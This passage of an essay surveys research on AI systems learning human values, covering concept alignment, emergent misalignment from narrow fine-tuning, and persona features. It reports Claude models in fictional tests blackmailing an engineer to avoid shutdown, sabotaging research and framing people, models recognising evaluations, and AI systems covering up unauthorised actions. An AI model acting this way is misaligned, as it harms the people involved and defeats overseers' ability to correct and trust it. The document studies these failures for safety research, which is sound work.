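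*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) gives an example of a missing concept. Young children think that pouring juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one makes more juice, because they don't yet have the adult concept of volume. Suppose a girl gives another child the tall glass and keeps a short one that holds the same amount. An adult who assumes the girl understands volume will think she divided the juice equally, but she thinks she gave the other child more. To recognise her generosity, the adult has to know that she believes the tall glass holds more.

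The observer can consider only the construals it can represent. Rane and colleagues gave their observer the correct construal to consider, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. But an observer that allowed every construal could explain any choice by inventing a strange belief. For example, Alice might hate coffee and think the bakery is a library. The method therefore needs to assume that some construals are more likely than others, and that people choose sensibly given what they believe.

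Their 2024 paper argues for aligning concepts more generally and discusses ways to measure progress, but it doesn't extend the experiment to realistic settings. The 2023 result is best regarded as showing that the problem can occur.

### Whether human-like similarities help a learner of values

A learner that has the right concepts may also need less feedback. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether AI systems learn values better if they find the same actions similar as people do. (This Griffiths is a psychologist, not the philosopher who wants to drop the word "innate".)

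Suppose a learner has learned that people rate stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper at 10 out of 100 and buying a coffee at 80, and must guess their rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. If it judges refusing to pay nine times as similar to stealing as to buying coffee, a weighted average gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. But a learner that compares actions by the length of their descriptions will judge refusing to pay closer to buying coffee. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it guesses 59 and may refuse to pay.

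Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions like these. They recruited 200 people to rate how similar the actions were and another 200 to rate them on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. They then took similarity scores from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received the human ratings as rewards. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

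On the new actions, programs with more human-like similarities chose actions with higher morality ratings (a correlation of 0.63) and chose fewer actions rated below 50 (−0.69). More human-like similarities went with higher average ratings on nine of the ten scales. The exception was how difficult an action is, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to differences in people's abilities.

They also compared the human similarity ratings directly with similarity in length:

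| Similarities given to the program | Average morality while learning | Actions rated below 50 while learning | Average morality on new actions | New actions rated below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 80.0 | 38 of 1,000 | 71.3 | 18 of 1,000 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 of 1,000 | 51.6 | 438 of 1,000 |

When the reward was the length of the description, the program that compared lengths did better during learning. So human-like similarities help a program learn human values, but do not help it learn everything.

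The evidence on safety is less consistent. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50 while they were learning. Wynn and colleagues say that most of these actions were rated just below 50 and that the programs chose far fewer very bad ones. The evidence on speed comes mainly from simulations, in which programs with better similarities needed fewer trials. But the researchers calculated the ideal similarities in these simulations from the morality scores, so good similarities already contained much of the information the programs had to learn.

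The human similarity ratings may also contain moral information, because people may find stealing similar to cheating a taxi driver partly because both are wrong. If so, the experiment shows that a learner benefits from concepts shaped by people's values, but not that value-free concepts would be enough.

Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions directly. The models chose almost no bad actions, which left little room for human-like similarities to help, and the correlations weakened to about 0.1 for average reward and −0.16 for bad actions. Only a harder test could show whether similarities still matter for systems that have learned from so much human writing. It is also unclear how well this works for people who disagree, because the ratings all came from English-speaking internet users in the United States and the researchers averaged them.

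### Whether people can extend a concept without using their values

Rane and colleagues want AI systems to learn people's concepts before their values. Miles argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that this order can't fully work. He criticizes a plan for getting AI systems to report what they know, called eliciting latent knowledge. Under this plan, a system would need human concepts but not human values, because designers would train it on factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and leave people to decide what they want.

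Miles argues that an AI system may propose plans that lead to very strange situations, in which people would have to revise their concepts. How they revise them depends on what they care about. Since the training questions are designed to leave values out, a system could learn exactly how people use a concept today and still not know how they would revise it.

Suppose a thief swaps a diamond on a pedestal for a copy that is identical atom for atom. Whether "the diamond" is still on the pedestal depends on what its owner cares about. An owner who wants to sell it may be satisfied with the copy, but one who inherited it from her grandmother won't be. Ordinary questions about diamonds would not have revealed this difference, because perfect copies never turn up in ordinary life.

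The concept DEATH is a real example. People could once tell that someone had died because their heart and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators allowed a person's heart to keep beating after their brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a person was dead, and knowing all the medical facts did not settle it. Their answer depended partly on what they thought was important about being alive, and it affected when doctors could stop treatment or remove organs.

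But people seem to extend other concepts without consulting their values. When biologists decided that whales are not fish, they relied on anatomy and ancestry, not on how much anyone cared about whales. A child who believes that zebras share a hidden nature can use facts about that nature to decide whether an animal without stripes is a zebra. One could call a preference for useful scientific categories a value, but that would make Miles's claim much less surprising. The claim therefore looks too strong for all concepts, though it is more plausible for those people use to decide how to treat things, such as DEATH, PERSON, CONSENT and HARM.

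The system might also avoid extending the concept. It could report that an exact copy is on the pedestal and the original is in the thief's pocket, and let the owner decide what to call it. This works if she can understand the description. But the system can't report every fact about the room, so it has to choose which ones to mention. To choose the swap and not the dust on the pedestal, it needs some idea of what she cares about.

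Another option is to predict what people would say about the strange case. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule this out, since an observer can predict behaviour without knowing the reward behind it. However, people's answers may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. The system would then need a normative assumption to decide which of their possible answers to respect.

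Researchers could test the claim by teaching the same new concept to two groups with different values, using the same ordinary examples, then showing both groups an unusual case. If the groups agreed about the ordinary cases but disagreed about the unusual one in ways that matched their values, the result would support Miles.

He and Rane and colleagues can both be right. A learner could start with ordinary concepts such as BISCUIT and HURT, use them to learn what people care about, and then use those values to extend the concepts to strange cases.

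The arguments and experiments support four candidates for what a learner of human values needs besides feedback:

- An assumption that people mostly act in ways that serve their goals, and make certain kinds of mistakes. Without it, any behaviour fits any reward, including the opposite of the true one, and preferring simple explanations does not help. This candidate has the strongest support, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved most of what it relies on.
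- Expectations about which goals people are likely to have. Someone who walks along a canal to a bakery may want the walk or the bread, and an observer who can't change the route has to rely on what people usually want. A child may get some of these expectations from her own likes and dislikes.
- A set of concepts like the ones people use, with some idea of which ones a particular person is using. Otherwise, the learner mistakes ignorance for preference and generalises from feedback in the wrong way. The evidence comes from small grids and 50 written actions, and a system might acquire such concepts through pretraining on human text instead of starting with them.
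- A way of extending concepts to new cases that takes account of what people care about. The support for this is an argument and some examples, such as the copied diamond and the definition of death, and it applies mainly to concepts that affect how people treat one another.

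## What language models show about learning values from text and feedback

Language models learn concepts before they get feedback, which makes them a useful test of how much the concepts help. A language model is a neural network that writes text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It first learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and then from ratings of its own answers.

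### Prediction first, then feedback

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network is given part of a text and predicts the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). It gives every possible word a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a story contains the sentence "He felt guilty because he had broken his promise." A network that gave "promise" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss. A network that represents promises in some way will be better at predicting what people feel guilty about and when others get angry with them, even though nobody has explained to it what a promise is.

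A pretrained network can continue a swindler's letter as readily as a nurse's advice. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, which they call fine-tuning. Then raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(r_B − r_A)]

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, raters should prefer A 88% of the time. This is the same formula used for the woman choosing between coffee and tea, now applied to the raters. Finally, the network is trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that get high scores from the reward model.

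In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed using this kind of feedback to align AI systems. They conjectured that alignment might be easier for systems that can do many things in the real world, since these may have had to learn concepts such as cooperation, fairness and what other people think. People would then only have to indicate which concepts they meant. If a system already has 1,000 concepts, including FAIR, picking out FAIR takes about 10 bits, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no ratings could be enough in principle. A system without the concept would need enough ratings to learn what makes a wage, a queue or a divorce settlement fair.

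They also warned that a system without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. Image classifiers, for example, can make absurd mistakes after changes to a picture that people hardly notice. In an experiment with Atari games, an agent trained against a fixed reward model got higher and higher scores from the model while its real score in the game plummeted.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a mathematical reason to take this warning seriously. Two networks can do equally well in training and still behave differently in new situations. And when a Bayesian learner has limited data, it may even prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one. Roughly, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of

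n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose "agree with the user" has a loss of 0.12 and a complexity of 10, while "be honest and kind" has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 30. With 1,000 examples, flattery comes to 189 and honest kindness to 307, so the learner prefers flattery even though it fits the ratings less well. With 20,000 examples the totals are 2,499 and 2,297, and honest kindness wins. It is uncertain how closely the training of real networks follows this formula.

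### Value concepts inside the models

In the experiment with 50 everyday actions, language models chose almost none of the actions that people had rated as immoral. Choosing well from a short list is a fairly easy test, so it helps to check whether anything inside a model functions as a value concept.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to harmful intentions. They gave it 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found features inside the model that respond to harm, interact with a refusal feature and draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. When they suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

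So the model could still find most of the answers, and its detection of harm was interfering. People can express harmful intentions in endless ways, which suggests that the model has something more abstract than a list of words. But such statements may often share words like "poison". The researchers also present the work as preliminary.

Other studies have found representations of character. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity at each word as a sum of a few items from a very long list. They work out what an item represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Then they test it by steering, which means adding some amount α of that direction and watching how the model's answers change:

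new activity = old activity + α × direction

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined 2.1 million features in OpenAI's GPT-4o. One, which they call the "toxic persona", activates most strongly on speech by morally questionable characters. Others activate on sarcastic advice or scathing reviews. The words that activate these features often have no obvious connection with what the features represent, so the features seem to track what sort of person is speaking. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona makes it give malicious answers on many subjects. A feature with such wide effects comes closer to Carey's standard for a concept than a video model's high surprise score does.

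### How bad advice about one subject spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code included malicious advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

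Wang and colleagues produced this effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, money, cars, maths and science. When they asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

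Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, using only a score that was higher for wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a character such as a "bad boy". A model trained on written examples of bad answers might pick up a malicious attitude from their wording, but a score can't describe malice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training tapped into a representation the model already had.

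Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including nasty ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens whichever characters would give it. Bayes' rule shows why the result could be so broad. Suppose a model considers three kinds of person who might be writing its answers. One, a careful adviser, gives a particular bad answer about cars with probability 0.001, and the other two each give it with probability 0.2.

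| Who is writing | At the start | After one bad answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful adviser | 0.9899 | 0.329 | 0.002 |
| A malicious person | 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.988 |
| Someone careful about everything except cars | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A malicious person and a person who is conscientious about everything except cars are equally likely to give the bad car advice, so more of it can never change the odds between them. The malicious person stays 100 times as likely, because books and the internet contain many malicious people and few of the other kind. Infants may be making a similar inference when they see a character hinder somebody and then stop expecting it to share things equally.

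Good advice on other subjects would help distinguish the malicious person from the one with a blind spot about cars. If the malicious person answers a health question well 10% of the time and the other person does so 90% of the time, three good answers about health would shift the odds from 100 to 1 for malice to about 7 to 1 against. Networks don't literally calculate these odds, but mixed training does seem to help. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. Only one became clearly misaligned, and it gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples on the same subject, and some misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

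Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these characters. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.4% after good advice. Steering Google's Gemma 3 by strengthening a feature that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Steering with features picked at random from those that had changed most in training had almost no effect.

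Next, they searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these documents mostly made the models incoherent, even after the researchers rewrote the documents as answers to questions. They also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to about 10%, compared with about 4% for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant, rather than teach the model a new one.

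They can't show that these documents created the features, because the developers have not published their training data. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add evidence that what a model has already learned influences how the effects of bad training spread. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

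The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. When they instead used a similar amount of good health advice, 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Training a model to behave well can also improve its behaviour in situations it wasn't trained on, though this seems to need more help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure of its Claude 4 models in fictional tests. In these tests, a model works by itself inside an organisation and can pursue its goal by unethical means. In one, it reads emails revealing that the man who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In others, it can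 sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to act by itself, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

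They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar situations does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

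The advice is very different from the tests, because in the advice a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. It still worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, and the model trained on it also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. It was crucial that Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

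The persona explanation suggests why examples of good behaviour alone did so little. A decent person would refuse to blackmail the engineer, but so would a timid person or a schemer who expected to get caught. Refusing is therefore weak evidence of good character, and the reasons for refusing are much stronger evidence. Shard theory gives a similar explanation, since a model that reasons about the victim's interests before it refuses is representing those interests when training updates it.

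Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. So the bias that determines how a learner generalises from examples can itself come from text, much as the learner with the bags of marbles got its overhypothesis from earlier bags.

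Good scores on these tests don't prove good motives. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's evaluations, partly because it realised they were tests. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but they might still have found the situation suspicious. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on scenarios like the tests. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

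### Whether alignment training usually generalises

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives a less hopeful picture in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

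This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they also found that the obvious method generalised badly. They report results for the best of many datasets, judged on a few kinds of test, whereas Lindsey describes what often happens. The incidents are stronger evidence than a good score on a fictional dilemma, because they happened while models were in use.

Other work suggests that better methods can narrow the gap, at least for known problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents had public benchmarks to guide their search, and no such benchmarks exist for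 failures that haven't been identified.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its models' behaviour broadly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

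### Concepts from people who already had them

These findings give empiricists some support. Nobody programmed HARM or FAIR into these language models. They began with random weights and a general learning method, and they acquired representations that respond to harm and bad character and affect their behavior. If Moore and Fodor were both right, either these models don't learn by testing hypotheses, or what they have is not quite the concept GOOD.

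Nativists can answer that people who already had the concepts wrote the text. A network that learns about objects from video has to find them in raw recordings, while one that learns about cruelty from books gets the word, thousands of examples, the victims' complaints and the excuses. The second network's success shows that human writing contains enough information to recover human value concepts. It is little evidence of whether a toddler could build them from being pushed over and scolded, because toddlers can't read and a model reads far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

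A model might also have only the concept WHAT PEOPLE CALL GOOD, which Moore would insist is different from GOOD. It is hard to think of a question whose answer would reveal which concept a model has, because models are trained on text in which people ask whether what everyone calls good really is good, and they can discuss this too.

The nativists' reply is convincing about children, but it implies that an AI that can study what people write may not need innate value concepts, even if the writers did. Leike and colleagues' conjecture also looks fairly good, because three million tokens of advice, very little compared with what a model reads in pretraining, changed the model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the advice. However, a model that understands good character from a few examples has usually learned about bad character as well, and equally little feedback can select that instead.

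### Whether the concepts bring motives with them

People who stress innate rewards can accept all of this and still object that it concerns concepts rather than motivation, since a model with a good concept of harm could use it to do harm.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to separating a model's concept of honesty from its inclination to be honest. Researchers found the direction in the activity of Llama 3.3, a large open model, that corresponds to honesty. They then trained the model on risky financial advice. Its misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. But when they steered the misaligned model along the direction they had found before this training, its honesty score rose to as much as 79.4%. The model apparently still represented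 honesty in the same way but had become less inclined to be honest. Steering also reduced the misaligned answers, but only to between 21% and 24%, so dishonesty was only part of the problem.

Emergent misalignment also suggests that a model's good motives, if it has any, are shallow. Most mechanics who give bad advice about cars don't also recommend robbing banks. Byrnes could explain this by their social drives, since a mechanic who misleads his customers still feels bad when his friends suffer. A small amount of training can change the character of a model that lacks such drives, and an even smaller amount can change it back.

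Still, Anthropic holds in its *persona selection model* that AI assistants appear to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil this. This fits Byrnes's view that language models imitate people. An imitated motive may work like a real one for as long as the imitation lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning, which is encouraging. But that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it rewarded the behaviour they wanted to preserve and could not show whether an unrewarded motive would fade.

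### Experiments that could settle more of this

Researchers could test how much a model depends on other people's value concepts by training one network on ordinary text and another on text without moral words, praise or blame. They could then give both the same ratings of harmful and harmless acts and count how many each needs to judge new cases well. If the second network learned nearly as fast, empiricists would have a much stronger case. If it kept grouping acts by superficial features, such as noise or the use of hands, nativists could say that the first network got its value concepts from people's writing. Filtering the text would be difficult because people's values also influence which events they write about. A network trained only on video from children's head cameras would avoid this problem, but current ones may understand too little about people for a fair test.

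In a smaller experiment, researchers could test Leike and colleagues' conjecture directly by suppressing a model's features that represent harm while it learns from feedback, and checking whether it then needs more ratings.

Vetter and colleagues propose two more experiments. People could write the questions and answers based on the documents about villains, which would show whether the conversational format or the style of model-written text causes the misalignment. Researchers could also add such documents to pretraining or remove them, to test whether the documents create the characters that bad training later brings out. Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing power to do this themselves.

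Testing motives would take longer. Researchers could train a model as Kutasov and colleagues did, then put it through a long course of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks where honesty is never rewarded and lies often go unnoticed. If Byrnes is right, the model's honesty would fade, starting in situations where nobody checks. Under shard theory, its honesty might last if the model rarely considered lying and so was seldom rewarded for it. The researchers would have to keep the model from detecting the test, and they should track its internal representation of honesty throughout. If the model began to lie while that representation stayed the same, it would have lost the motive to be honest but kept the concept of honesty.
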